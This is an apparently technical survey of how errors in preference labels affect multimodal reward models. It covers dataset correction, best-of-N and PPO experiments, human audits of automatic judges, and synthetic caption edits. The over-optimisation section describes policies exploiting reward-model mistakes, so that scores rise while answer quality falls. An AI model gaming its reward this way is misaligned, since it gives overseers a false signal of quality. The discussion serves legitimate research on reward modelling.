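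They then added about 472,000 pairs from five public datasets (RLAIF-V, VLFeedback, POVID, WildVision-Battle and MM-RLHF) and trained a reward model on all the data. For comparison, they trained models after correcting the public data in two rounds. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Mean" is the simple average of the three benchmark accuracies, and "Overall" is the accuracy across all test pairs combined.

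| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Mean | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial data | 470,000 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 84.7 | 81.0 | 79.4 |
| With unchecked public data | 942,000 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 92.9 | 81.7 | 75.5 |
| After one round of correction | 869,000 | 82.1 | 79.4 | 82.4 | 81.3 | 80.0 |
| After two rounds | 929,000 | 83.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 | 84.1 | 80.5 |

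Doubling the data lowered overall accuracy by 3.9 points, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the public datasets contain considerable noise. But mean accuracy across the three benchmarks rose slightly. The two figures differ because Multimodal RewardBench supplies 77% of the test pairs and so largely determines overall accuracy. The model judged about 240 fewer pairs correctly on Multimodal RewardBench, 15 fewer on VL-RewardBench, which is within sampling error, and 14 more on MM-RLHF-RewardBench.

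The gain of 14 probably has little to do with label quality. The added datasets included MM-RLHF, and the earlier comparison of datasets showed that training on it helps far more on its own benchmark than on other benchmarks. The corrected runs fit this explanation, since accuracy on MM-RLHF-RewardBench rose from 82.4% after the first round, which left out MM-RLHF, to 89.4% after the second, which included it.

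Something similar might explain the loss on Multimodal RewardBench. The five datasets differ in their questions, the models that wrote the answers and the length of the preferred answers. In POVID, for example, the chosen answer is usually the shorter one. Accuracy on the safety pairs in Multimodal RewardBench depends heavily on length preferences, so a shift in the preferred length could make the reward model judge many pairs wrongly even if every training label were correct. The results include only one figure per benchmark, so they don't show whether the 240 lost pairs were concentrated among the safety pairs.

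The comparison with the corrected data is better evidence of label error. The corrected set has only 13,000 fewer pairs than the unchecked one, so the questions and answers were nearly the same in both. The correction must have worked mostly by changing labels, and the model trained on the corrected set regained everything it had lost on Multimodal RewardBench. Neither the amount of data nor the style of the answers can easily explain this recovery.

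It is unclear whether the new labels are more correct or just more consistent. The team changed the labels using general vision-language models and reward models, including one trained on the team's own initial data. Labels that follow one standard are easier to learn from than labels that follow six, even if that standard is wrong in places. Human annotators could settle the question by judging a few hundred of the pairs whose labels changed, without knowing which label was new. Repeating each training run would also help, since the team reports only one result for each dataset.

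### From the reward model to the policy

Wu used best-of-N to test whether a reward model's lower benchmark score leads to worse answers. A Gemma model wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, each reward model picked the reply it scored highest, and the clean reward model graded all the picks. The clean model's own picks scored 0.335 higher than a random reply, while picks by the model trained on 50% swapped labels scored no higher than random.

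The clean model was used to grade all the models, including itself, so its advantage is partly circular. The experiment measures how far the corrupted models' choices depart from the clean model's, which is related to quality but not the same.

The highest score each reward model gave rose as the number of replies grew, even for the model trained on labels that contained no information. This is inevitable because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 16. A rising reward is therefore not evidence that the replies are improving.

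*Two Minds Better Than One* tests how errors in a reward model's training labels affect policies trained with it. The researchers trained two policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The first used a reward model trained on clean labels, and the second used one trained with 30% of the labels flipped. On the requests for help in HH-RLHF, the first policy had a win rate of 74.3% and the second had 48.7%.

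These figures add up to more than 100%, so the two policies were not compared directly with each other. According to the paper's general description of its method, GPT-4 compared each policy's replies with the target replies from supervised fine-tuning, the training stage before reinforcement learning. If that also holds for this experiment, the second policy's replies were about as good as the targets, and the first policy's were clearly better. Determining whether PPO improved or damaged the second policy would also require its win rate before PPO.

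A separate measurement suggests that at least the later part of training made the policy worse. The researchers scored the policy with a larger, independently trained reward model from the OpenAssistant project instead of human judges. The scores of the policy trained with the corrupted reward model fell late in training. That policy also moved further from the reference policy than the one trained with clean labels did.

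That last result is unexpected because random flips compress the scores, and smaller score differences should change the policy less. One possible reason is that many PPO implementations rescale rewards to a standard spread, which would undo the compression. The useful signal would still be weaker, and the reward model's accidental preferences would make up more of what the policy learns.

The harm was much smaller with DPO. In the same paper, flipping 20% of the labels lowered the win rate of a policy trained with DPO from 86.0% to 83.5% on helpfulness and from 71.0% to 69.5% on harmlessness, with ties counted as half a win. The lower flip rate accounts for some of the difference. DPO also learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas PPO keeps generating new answers and scoring them with the reward model, so it has many more chances to encounter a wrong score.

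Errors in the original HH-RLHF labels also harm training. In one pair, a user asks how to steal a neighbour's jewellery. The chosen reply explains how to break in, while the rejected one avoids giving advice. The researchers ranked the training pairs by average loss and trained a reward model on the half with the lowest loss. The resulting policy won 40.7% of comparisons on helpfulness and lost 21.6%, while a policy based on the full dataset won 32.0% and lost 25.0%. On harmlessness, the policy based on the lowest-loss half won 64.3% of comparisons, up from 40.3% with the full dataset.

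Half of the data worked better than all of it, although some of the discarded pairs were probably correct but difficult. Selecting by loss works well on random errors. When the researchers flipped 40% of the labels, 78% of the pairs in the highest-loss 40% had flipped labels. However, like Cleanlab, this kind of filter would miss most systematic errors.

### Over-optimisation

The decline late in PPO training is an example of over-optimisation. As a policy adapts to a reward model, its answers at first improve by both the reward model's scores and human judgment. Past some point, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton were the first to measure this systematically, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models to imitate it, and tracked the gold model's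 and the imitations' scores as they optimised against the imitations.

In Wu's best-of-N experiment, the gain disappeared as the labels got worse, but the grades did not fall below those of a random reply. Over-optimisation in the full sense requires bad answers that the reward model rates above good ones, and these can be very rare.

Suppose a policy writes captions whose true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model ranks them correctly except for one in 200, which contains an invented detail. These captions have a true quality of −1 but score higher than any ordinary caption. If test pairs come from the same policy, only about 1% include such a caption, so the reward model's accuracy is above 99%. The table shows the results of best-of-N sampling with this reward model.

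| Captions sampled | Chance of returning an overrated caption | Average true quality of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.0 |
| 4 | 2% | 1.0 |
| 16 | 8% | 1.6 |
| 64 | 27% | 1.4 |
| 256 | 72% | 0.1 |

Quality improves up to about 16 samples and then falls. At 256 samples, almost all of the benefit from selection is gone. Every row uses the same reward model, with the same accuracy, and differs only in the number of samples.

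Reinforcement learning also favors overrated captions, by making them more probable. Suppose ordinary captions all get the same score and overrated ones score 3 points higher. Under the standard objective, the ideal policy writes overrated captions 9% of the time if β is 1, 67% if β is 0.5 and 99% if β is 0.3. A stronger penalty for moving away from the reference policy (a higher β) delays the problem but also limits how much the policy can improve.

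A reward model can look robust to label errors in one experiment and still train a policy poorly in another, because pairwise accuracy is an average over the pairs in a test set, while optimisation picks out the highest-scoring of all the answers a policy can write. Label errors that lower accuracy by a point or two may have little effect on the scores of ordinary answers but make the scores of a few kinds of answer much too high. During training, a policy also starts to write answers that were rare or absent in the test set.

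Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of a mistake. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model misordered 433 pairs on RewardBench. On those pairs, it scored the worse answer 3.8 points higher on average, and about 20 points higher in the most extreme cases. A model trained on the graded labels misordered 282 pairs, with an average gap of 0.5 points and none above 2.5. The two models may not score on the same scale, so the averages aren't strictly comparable. But a policy trained against the first model can gain far more reward by exploiting a 20-point error than a 0.1-point error.

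Optimisation concentrates these mistakes, which also makes them easier to find. In the caption example, a person who checks 20 random captions will probably find no overrated ones, since the expected number is 0.1. Among 20 captions chosen by best-of-64, the expected number is between five and six.

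## How far can a few human labels correct many automatic ones?

A developer can use a few hundred human labels to measure how often an automatic assessor is wrong and on which kinds of pair, and then use those measurements to correct labels that no person has checked. This can help even when the assessor labels hundreds of thousands of pairs, far more than people can.

### Auditing the assessor

In an audit, people label a random sample of the pairs without seeing the assessor's choices. The developer then counts the disagreements, overall and for each type of pair.

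The assessor in an earlier example was wrong on 5% of plain pairs and on 80% of pairs in which only the false caption had an explanation. An audit of 400 pairs would find about 16 errors in 320 plain pairs and 64 errors in 80 pairs with an explanation. Although the overall error rate of 20% looks tolerable, the 80% rate does not, and 80 pairs are enough to measure it to within about 9 points. The developer can then reverse every label on pairs of that type, which cuts their error rate from 80% to 20% and the overall rate to 8%. Using human labels to outvote the assessor on 20,000 such pairs instead would take more than 12,000 correct labels.

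The correction depends on sorting the pairs by the right feature. If the developer sorted the same 400 pairs into photographs and charts, both groups might show an error rate near 20%, and the developer would have no reason to change any label. Reading the 80 disagreements is a good way to find the right feature, since 64 of them would involve an explanation. The developer can then confirm the pattern on a fresh sample.

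Rare types need deliberate sampling. If 1% of pairs are of some type, a random audit of 400 pairs contains about four of them. The developer can instead draw 50 pairs of each type and weight the results by how common the types are.

Annotators also make mistakes, which count as disagreements in the audit. With only a few hundred pairs to label, however, a developer can usually collect three votes on each to reduce these errors.

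### Correcting an average

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a policy's captions are free of hallucinations. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analyse the standard way to combine many automatic verdicts with a few human ones, called the prediction-powered estimator:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j)$$

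Here *s̃* is the assessor's verdict on a caption and *s* is the human verdict. Each is 1 if the caption is judged accurate and 0 otherwise. The first term averages the assessor's verdicts on *N* captions that people haven't checked. The second is the average difference between the human and automatic verdicts on the *n* audited captions.

If an automatic assessor accepts 60% of the captions in a small audited sample and people accept 50%, it is too lenient by about 10 points. If it accepts 62% of all 100,000 captions, the corrected estimate of the share people would accept is 52%. The correction is unbiased however biased the assessor is, but the small sample limits its precision.

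How much the automatic verdicts help depends on how often they are wrong. Suppose half of the captions are accurate and the assessor is wrong at a rate *e*, equally often in each direction. With unlimited automatic verdicts, the first term has no sampling error. The difference in the second term is 0 when the human and automatic verdicts agree and 1 or −1 when they don't, so its variance is *e*. A human verdict on its own has a variance of 0.25, so each audited caption is worth 0.25/*e* ordinary human labels.

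A developer can do better by giving the automatic verdicts a weight λ between 0 and 1. The estimate is the human average on the audited sample, plus λ times the result of taking the assessor's average on the unaudited captions minus its average on the audited ones. The best weight here is 1 − 2*e*, which raises the value of each human label to 1/(1 − ρ²). The correlation between the human and automatic verdicts, ρ, is also 1 − 2*e* in this case.

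| Assessor's error rate | Value of a human label without weighting | Value with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 2.78 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 30% | 0.83 | 1.19 |

If the assessor's error rate is 20%, 400 audited captions are as informative as 500 human labels with the unweighted estimator, or 625 with the weighted one. At 30%, the unweighted estimator is worse than using the human labels alone. GPT-5.2 reversed between a quarter and a third of the pairs on the three image benchmarks, so a judge with a similar error rate would save very few human labels.

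Another approach estimates the assessor's error rates and uses them to correct its overall acceptance rate. If the assessor accepts a share *t* of accurate captions, a share *f* of inaccurate ones, and a share *a* overall, the true share of accurate captions is (*a* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*). For example, if *t* is 90% and *f* is 30%, an overall acceptance rate of 60% implies that half of the captions are accurate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses these two rates in its estimate and has a version for judges whose error rates vary between kinds of output.

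Developers can safely reuse such rates for the next policy without a new audit only if the rates stay the same. In the JUPE experiments, plausible explanations made judges accept more wrong answers. A policy that starts to write such explanations would therefore change *f*, and the old audit would overstate the policy's accuracy.

### The limit for a weak judge

Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge agrees with the true verdicts at least half of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, then the squared correlation ρ² is at most one half. Such a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many automatic verdicts the developer collects.

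The value of 2.78 in the table is consistent with this result because the assumption fails there. The assessor agrees with people 90% of the time, while the policy is right only 50% of the time. If the policy improves until 90% of its captions are accurate, the assumption holds, and the same assessor becomes much less useful. Out of 1,000 captions, it rejects 90 of the 100 inaccurate ones and 90 of the 900 accurate ones, so half of its rejections are false alarms. The value of a human label falls to 1.64.

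High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will save any human labels. In this example, a judge that accepts 90% of captions at random would agree with the truth 82% of the time and accept the right share of captions, yet its verdicts would contain no information about individual captions. High agreement also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of policies. Without a correction, a judge with 85% agreement can be too lenient by 15 points on one policy and too strict by 15 on another, so it is certain to rank two policies correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

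The proof assumes that verdicts are either right or wrong, that the developer audits a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased. For judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit only for the prediction-powered estimator. In their experiments on two text benchmarks with judges from 2024, yes-or-no verdicts more than doubled the value of a human label only when leading models judged a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B.

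The limit is less strict for a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the policy. If the judge makes half as many, one human label can be worth up to four. This could easily happen when the judge has a reference answer and the policy doesn't, since comparing a caption with "a red fence" is easier than identifying the colour from a photograph.

### From an average to a reward model

These figures apply to estimating one average. A reward model has to order many kinds of pairs correctly, and an overall error rate doesn't identify the labels that need changing. Still, the same correction can be applied to the training loss:

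$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\tilde y_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\ell(y_j)-\ell(\tilde y_j)\big]$$

where ℓ(*ỹ*) is the loss with the assessor's label and ℓ(*y*) is the loss with the human one. On average, this equals the loss the developer would get if people had labelled every pair.

With the Bradley-Terry loss, the correction is zero on audited pairs where the human and assessor labels agree. Where they disagree, let *d* be the score of the human choice minus the score of the assessor's choice. The correction is then −log σ(*d*) + log σ(−*d*), which equals −*d*. Its gradient is constant, so each disagreement pushes the scores apart in favour of the human choice equally strongly, however large *d* becomes.

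Because that force is constant, a large network can memorise the few audited disagreements and lower the loss without limit by widening their score gaps, while learning nothing about other pairs. The correction is safer for a model with very few adjustable weights, such as one weight for each type of pair.

It also helps less on matters of taste. If a pair splits people 55 to 45, even an assessor that always picks the majority's favourite disagrees with 45% of individual annotators, so the correction is about as noisy as the human labels.

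A more stable option is to use the audit's error rates in a loss that corrects for random flips, such as the one Chowdhury and colleagues analysed. For a flip rate *e*, the corrected loss is

$$\ell_e(d) = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(d) - e\,\ell(-d)}{1-2e}, \qquad \ell(d) = -\log\sigma(d)$$

where *d* is now the lead of the answer that the label favours. Averaged over random flips, it equals the ordinary loss with correct labels, so it also removes the compression of scores that random errors cause.

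This formula can correct a systematic error only if it uses a separate error rate for each type of pair, rather than a single rate for the whole dataset. For the pairs with an explanation, *e* is 0.8, so the denominator is negative, and the formula in effect reverses the labels and treats the reversed labels as 20% wrong. A few hundred human labels can thus change what the reward model learns from thousands of automatic ones, if the errors within each type are close to random.

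The value of a human label in this kind of training depends on how many kinds of error the developer has to estimate and how well the reward model can tell the corresponding pairs apart.

### Where to spend human labels

A random audit gives an unbiased estimate of the assessor's error rate, but most of its labels only confirm the assessor's choice. Developers who want to correct as many errors as possible often send annotators the pairs on which two assessors disagree.

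Suppose two automatic assessors are each wrong on 20% of pairs, and both are wrong on the same 8%. They disagree on 24% of pairs. If the developer uses one assessor's labels by default, half of those labels are wrong on the disputed pairs, so 1,000 human labels there correct about 500 errors. Using the 1,000 human labels on randomly chosen pairs corrects about 200.

But even if humans labelled every disputed pair, 8% of the dataset would still be wrong, because the assessors agree on those errors. About one in ten of the labels they agree on is wrong, and a developer who reviews only disputes would not find these errors. This gap is serious because language-model judges tend to make the same mistakes. Using 200 of the human labels to check a random sample of agreed pairs would uncover about 21 of these errors, enough to reveal a common pattern.

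Learned routing tries to predict where a human label will help most. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues built a router that sends each text comparison either to people or to a language model. They used 10,000 comparisons with both human and automatic labels to train a model that predicts how well a reward model will perform with a given mixture of the two. The router then chooses the mixture with the best predicted performance.

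On RewardBench, reward models trained on the chosen mixtures did 7% to 13% better than those trained on human labels alone or automatic labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate complexity or moderate safety concerns. The improvement over human labels alone is encouraging because it doesn't come simply from buying more of them.

Routing requires many human labels at the start, however. For images, 10,000 comparisons with human labels would be as many as LLaVA-RLHF collected in total. A router for text also can't predict which photographs a judge tends to misread, so a developer would need to train a new one on image comparisons. And if both the router's training and its evaluation rely on benchmarks that reward, say, longer answers, the router may send comparisons to whichever source also favors longer answers.

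### Cleaning the data without new human labels

For DT2IT-MRM, Zhang and colleagues corrected existing datasets with models alone, in three steps:

1. Several reward models vote on every pair, which gives an estimate of how strongly they prefer the chosen answer. The estimate is negative if they prefer the rejected one. The team sorts the negative pairs by strength and flips the labels of the most negative half.
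2. The team's own reward model scores every pair and keeps those on which it agrees with the label.
3. Several general vision-language models compare the answers in each remaining pair, in both orders. The majority verdict becomes the label, and the team discards ties.

The team then trains a new reward model on the corrected data and the earlier training data, repeats the last two steps on the whole collection, and trains once more. In the earlier comparison, this more than recovered the accuracy lost by adding unchecked data.

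Suppose a dataset wrongly marks the blue-fence caption as better. If the voting models strongly prefer the red-fence caption, the label is flipped. If their preference is weaker, the label stays, but it may still conflict with the team's reward model, in which case the vision-language models are used to settle the dispute. If the team's model also prefers the blue-fence caption, the wrong label goes into the training data without further checks. The most resource-intensive step therefore misses wrong labels that match the reward model's preference, as would sending only disputed labels to people.

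The procedure can also override human judgments, since the second round applied the same steps to the user votes in WildVision-Battle and the human rankings in MM-RLHF. This is an improvement when the models interpret an image more accurately than a careless voter, but when the models share a bias that the voter doesn't, it removes the labels that could have exposed that bias.

Noise-robust training keeps the labels but gives less influence to those that are probably wrong. One version estimates the probability that each label is correct and uses it as a weight:

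$$w = \frac{(1-e)\,\sigma(d)}{(1-e)\,\sigma(d) + e\,\sigma(-d)}$$

As before, *d* is the current reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, and *e* is the assumed flip rate. With *e* = 0.2, a label gets a weight of 0.97 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 0.35 if it scores 2 points lower. If the model has already learned the right order from many similar pairs, the weights reduce the influence of scattered errors.

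If the model has learned a systematic error, the weights favor wrong labels over correct ones. Suppose it scores a false caption that includes an explanation 2 points above the true one. The assessor's wrong labels on such pairs get a weight of 0.97, and correct human labels get 0.35. A developer who mixes human and automatic labels should therefore exempt the human labels from this kind of weighting.

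Other methods differ mainly in how they find labels that may be wrong. *Two Minds Better Than One* trains two reward models that select training pairs for each other, so each is less likely to reinforce its own mistakes. Pan and colleagues use optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching one distribution to another with the least total movement. All of these methods work only if the correct labels form a clearer pattern than the wrong ones.

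| Method | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with one flip rate | Corrects the score scale if the rate is right | Leaves them in place |
| Down-weighting or dropping labels that fit badly | Reduces their influence | Can strengthen them if they form the majority among similar pairs |
| Two reward models selecting pairs for each other | Removes many | Leaves those that both models learn |
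| Voting, flipping and re-annotation by other models | Removes many | Removes those that the other models don't share |
| Human audit by type of pair | Measures how common they are | Corrects those confined to a type the audit separates |

### What people added in Skywork-Reward-V2

The most direct evidence that automatic cleaning is not enough comes from work on text reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and used people and language models to select 26 million of them.

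The procedure began with eight rounds on a smaller set of under a million pairs. People verified some of the labels, called gold, and language models supplied the rest, called silver. In each round, the team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. The team then retrieved similar pairs from the unverified pool, up to eight for each gold pair the model got wrong and up to two for each one it got right with 75% confidence. This directed new labels to the kinds of pairs the model judged worst.

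Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. One human label could therefore guide the automatic labels on many similar pairs.

To filter the remaining tens of millions of pairs, the team trained a second reward model on human-verified labels alone. One filter kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the best reward model from the earlier rounds or the language-model judges. No person took part in this stage, but human labels had influenced both reward models.

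Liu and colleagues tested how much humans contributed by repeating the eight rounds with only language models and a reward model. The table gives the average score on reward-model benchmarks after the last round. Training on the uncorrected data gave a score of 72.2.

| Method | Kept pairs only | With discarded pairs added and their labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| With human guidance | 79.0 | 83.0 |
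| Without human guidance | 74.2 | 74.5 |

Flipping the discarded labels added four points with human guidance and almost nothing without it. A separate check suggests that the difference came from how accurate the flips were. When two existing reward models decided together which labels to flip, people agreed with 60% of the flips, so roughly two in five replaced a better label with a worse one. When the two reward models from the team's own procedure decided, people agreed with 92%. These results are a reason for caution about the flipping step in DT2IT-MRM, although that step flips only the labels that the voting models reject most strongly.

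In another experiment, limited to one round, filtering by language models raised the average score by 0.1 points and human filtering raised it by 2.3. Liu and colleagues conclude that fully automatic curation was unsatisfactory, and say they couldn't afford to run it at scale with the strongest reasoning models of the time. Newer models might narrow the gap, especially on mathematics and code, where the team found language models more reliable than its annotators.

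The human annotators could use search engines and language models, provided they made the final decision themselves. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. Adding automatically written notes on what a good answer should contain raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure with outside tools raised it to 3.2. Most of the benefit therefore came from people checking claims with good tools. An annotator of images could do the same by zooming in or looking up the name of an airport.

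Language models also marked many answers as correct or incorrect before the annotators saw them, to save time. This creates the same risk as ByteDance Seed's pre-filled rankings.

The human labels were also numerous by the standards of image data. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents each. The higher total equals the number of pairs in MM-RLHF. Human labels were a tiny share of the 26 million pairs, but a developer who copied the procedure for images would need a human dataset about as large as the largest public one.

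DT2IT-MRM corrected public datasets without new human labels, and the correction worked. This may not contradict the previous result, because the reward model that checked the datasets had already been trained on people's comparisons of generated images and on labels that the judge produced with reference answers.

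## Can training comparisons be obtained without judging new answers?

Developers can obtain most training comparisons without having annotators or automatic assessors decide which of two new answers is better. They can reuse preferences already collected for text, or deliberately damage a good answer so that they know in advance which version is worse.

### From text to captions to images

Many reasons for preferring an answer have nothing to do with images. An answer that ignores the question or contradicts itself is worse whether the question is about a photograph or a poem. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *RoVRM*, relied on this overlap to train a scalar reward model for images in three phases:

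1. The model learns from text comparisons in UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 340,000 pairs.
2. It learns from image comparisons in which a caption replaces the image. People wrote the captions for photographs from COCO, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the rest.
3. It learns from image comparisons with the images themselves.

In the second phase, the model would receive a description of the horse photograph, such as "two brown horses stand by a red fence", and could reject the blue-fence answer by comparing the two texts. In the third phase, it has to find the fence's colour in the photograph.

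The researchers used optimal transport to select text pairs that would change the reward model's weights in much the same way as the pairs in the next phase, and left out the other text pairs. Training on 20,000 selected text pairs worked better than training on 40,000.

They then used the reward model to pick the best of eight answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B. On LLaVA-Bench, a test of helpfulness graded by GPT-4, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 66.7 without selection, 73.6 with a reward model trained only on image pairs, and 82.0 with RoVRM. The hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell from 55.0% to 47.9% with the image-only reward model and to 40.6% with RoVRM. Leaving out RoVRM's text phase lowered the LLaVA-Bench score to 71.3, and leaving out its caption phase lowered it to 78.0, so the text comparisons contributed more.

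RoVRM did about as well with only 5,000 image pairs as the ordinary reward model did with 83,000. It did worse without any image pairs, especially in reinforcement learning.

RoVRM greatly reduces the number of image comparisons a developer needs, but the preferences it transfers come from models rather than people. A language model labelled the text pairs in UltraFeedback, and the image pairs come from RLAIF-V, which *Learning What Matters* (2026) describes as feedback from open-source models.

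### MSRL's gain on VL-RewardBench

In MSRL, Wang and colleagues apply the same sequence to a generative reward model that writes out its reasoning. The model first learns the required format from 40,000 worked examples, then trains by reinforcement learning on 400,000 text comparisons. After that, it trains on about 19,400 comparisons in which captions written by GPT-5 replace the images and videos.

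A further step helps the model move from captions to images. The caption-trained model writes several judgments of the same pair, and the researchers keep the most confident one that agrees with the majority verdict. The model then learns to produce the caption and that judgment from the image alone. Finally, it goes through reinforcement learning on about 20,000 comparisons with the original images and videos. Of these comparisons, 8,000 concern answers about images.

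The table shows accuracy in percent on VL-RewardBench for reward models with eight billion parameters.

| Training | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal pairs only | 57.2 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 66.6 |
| All stages of MSRL | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
| MSRL without the text stage | 62.7 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| MSRL without the last stage | 70.8 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 72.6 |

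The mean rose from 66.6% to 75.9%, but text preferences don't account for all of the increase. The model in the first row gives its verdict without written reasoning, so the comparison also includes the effects of reasoning and reinforcement learning. Removing the text stage lowers the score by 7.1 points, but it also removes the 40,000 worked examples.

MSRL also needs labels for the caption stage, because it builds that stage's comparisons from labelled image and video pairs. It uses a small labelled multimodal dataset more effectively but still needs one.

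### What text cannot teach about a photograph

During the text stage, the MSRL team froze the parts of the network that process images, so training could improve how the model uses visual information but not how well it perceives images. This matters because Park and colleagues found that judges often follow a false answer even when they can identify the relevant detail.

The eight-billion-parameter results roughly fit this account. Without the last stage, the model beat the baseline by 13.6 points on general requests and matched it on hallucination. But at four billion parameters, the full method gained 15.1 points on hallucination and only 5.8 on general requests. With one reported run at each size, the results don't establish which kinds of judgment benefit most from text.

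Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, ran a more direct test. They took a text-only reward model and a vision-language model, both trained from the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and combined the changes that training had made to their shared weights. The merged model kept the vision-language model's image encoder and the reward model's reward head, and needed no further training. The table gives its accuracy in percent on VL-RewardBench.

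| Reward model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 43.2 | 31.4 | 54.1 |
| Text only, with a caption of the image | 44.8 | 37.8 | 57.2 |
| Best merged model | 49.2 | 61.7 | 61.0 |

The text-only model picked the wrong answer in more than two thirds of the hallucination pairs, perhaps because an invented detail makes an answer look more informative. A caption from the vision-language model helped a little, and access to the image helped much more. Without the images, the merged model's accuracy over all pairs fell from 59.7% to 44.5%.

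Better captions can narrow this gap. MSRL replaced the VL-RewardBench images with GPT-5's captions, and caption-trained models scored between 73.8% and 75.5%, close to the finished model's result with images. A detailed caption apparently contains most of the information needed for this benchmark. But the reward model then depends on GPT-5's description of the image and can't correct mistakes in it, such as a red fence described as blue.

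Text comparisons can teach a reward model to prefer the answer that matches the evidence, but not to read a colour, count small objects or tell whether a detail is too blurred to identify. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) also report in *BaseReward* that text preferences improve judgments about images, but stress that developers have to select the data carefully. They note that MiMo-VL's developers use one reward model for text questions and another for multimodal ones, which avoids conflict between the two tasks but gives up the transfer from text to images.

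### Making one answer worse on purpose

In POVID, GPT-4V wrote the flawed answers and the reward model learned to recognise GPT-4V's additions, which is the main danger of this approach. Li and colleagues make the changes with a simple program instead of a model.

A program makes the training pairs by editing captions, starting with 70,000 from PixMo, a public collection of captioned web images. In one version of the training data, about two thirds of the edits replace words for colour, number, size or position. The rest add the end of another caption, reorder and drop sentences, or substitute the caption of a different image. The program makes 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core.

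The reward model is the trained layer described earlier, on top of a frozen network from the open Qwen3-VL family. The image and caption pass through the network, and the reward model averages the internal states for the caption's tokens at one chosen layer. It multiplies this average by trained weights to get a score. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss on batches of eight original and eight altered captions, and compares every original with every altered caption.

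The researchers used human labels only to choose a layer. They picked the one with the best results on Multimodal RewardBench, which was four layers before the last in the smallest model and twelve before the last in the largest. In the model with four billion parameters, the chosen layer beat the last layer by 5.8 points on the categories used for the choice. Picking one of 64 layers uses very little information from the labels, but it means that Multimodal RewardBench is no longer an independent test. The researchers did not use VL-RewardBench to choose the layer.

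The next table compares the largest scorer, built on the 32-billion-parameter model, with other results on VL-RewardBench. The Gemini figures come from the MSRL paper. The last-column values for Gemini 3 Pro and MSRL are calculated from each group's accuracy and size.

| Model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Mean of the three | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer on Qwen3-VL-32B | 47.5 | 81.0 | 66.3 | 64.9 | 72.4 |
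| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 62.4 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.6 | 78.9 | 86.7 | 73.4 | 77.4 |
| MSRL, 8B | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 | 76.8 |

The scorer beats GPT-4o by 6.6 points entirely because of the hallucination pairs, where it does better than every other model in the table. That is impressive for training data that a program can produce in seconds. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the scorer is well behind Gemini 3 Pro on reasoning. The scorer also doesn't use all of its network's ability. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the same Qwen3-VL model was right 64.6% of the time when the researchers prompted it as a judge, and 59.9% with the scorer.

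Scorers built on a frozen two-billion-parameter network reached 67.9% on VL-RewardBench when trained on 15,000 altered captions and 66.0% when trained on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V. Training the whole network on the RLAIF-V pairs raised the score from 66.0% to 73.5%, so judged answers can still be more useful to a developer who can train the whole network.

That 73.5% is somewhat inflated, because 326 of the benchmark's 1,247 pairs overlap with RLAIF-V's training data. On the other 921 pairs, the fully trained model scored 72.7%, and a frozen one trained only on word substitutions scored 74.7%. The overlap probably also helped the RLAIF-V model in its comparison with DT2IT-MRM.

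### What the scorer learns from altered captions

For an image *x*, let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that caption *y* appears as an original, and *q*(*y* | *x*) the probability that it appears as an altered copy. When training compares captions A and B, A is the original in proportion to *p*(A)*q*(B), and B is the original in proportion to *p*(B)*q*(A). With enough data, the learned score difference is the logarithm of the ratio between these two, as it is for any Bradley-Terry model. Apart from a fixed scale, the ideal score is therefore

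$$s(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)} + \text{constant}$$

A caption nine times as common among the originals as among the altered copies scores log 9 (about 2.2) higher than one equally common in both. The scorer therefore learns whatever separates originals from altered copies, which includes truth only if the edits make captions false.

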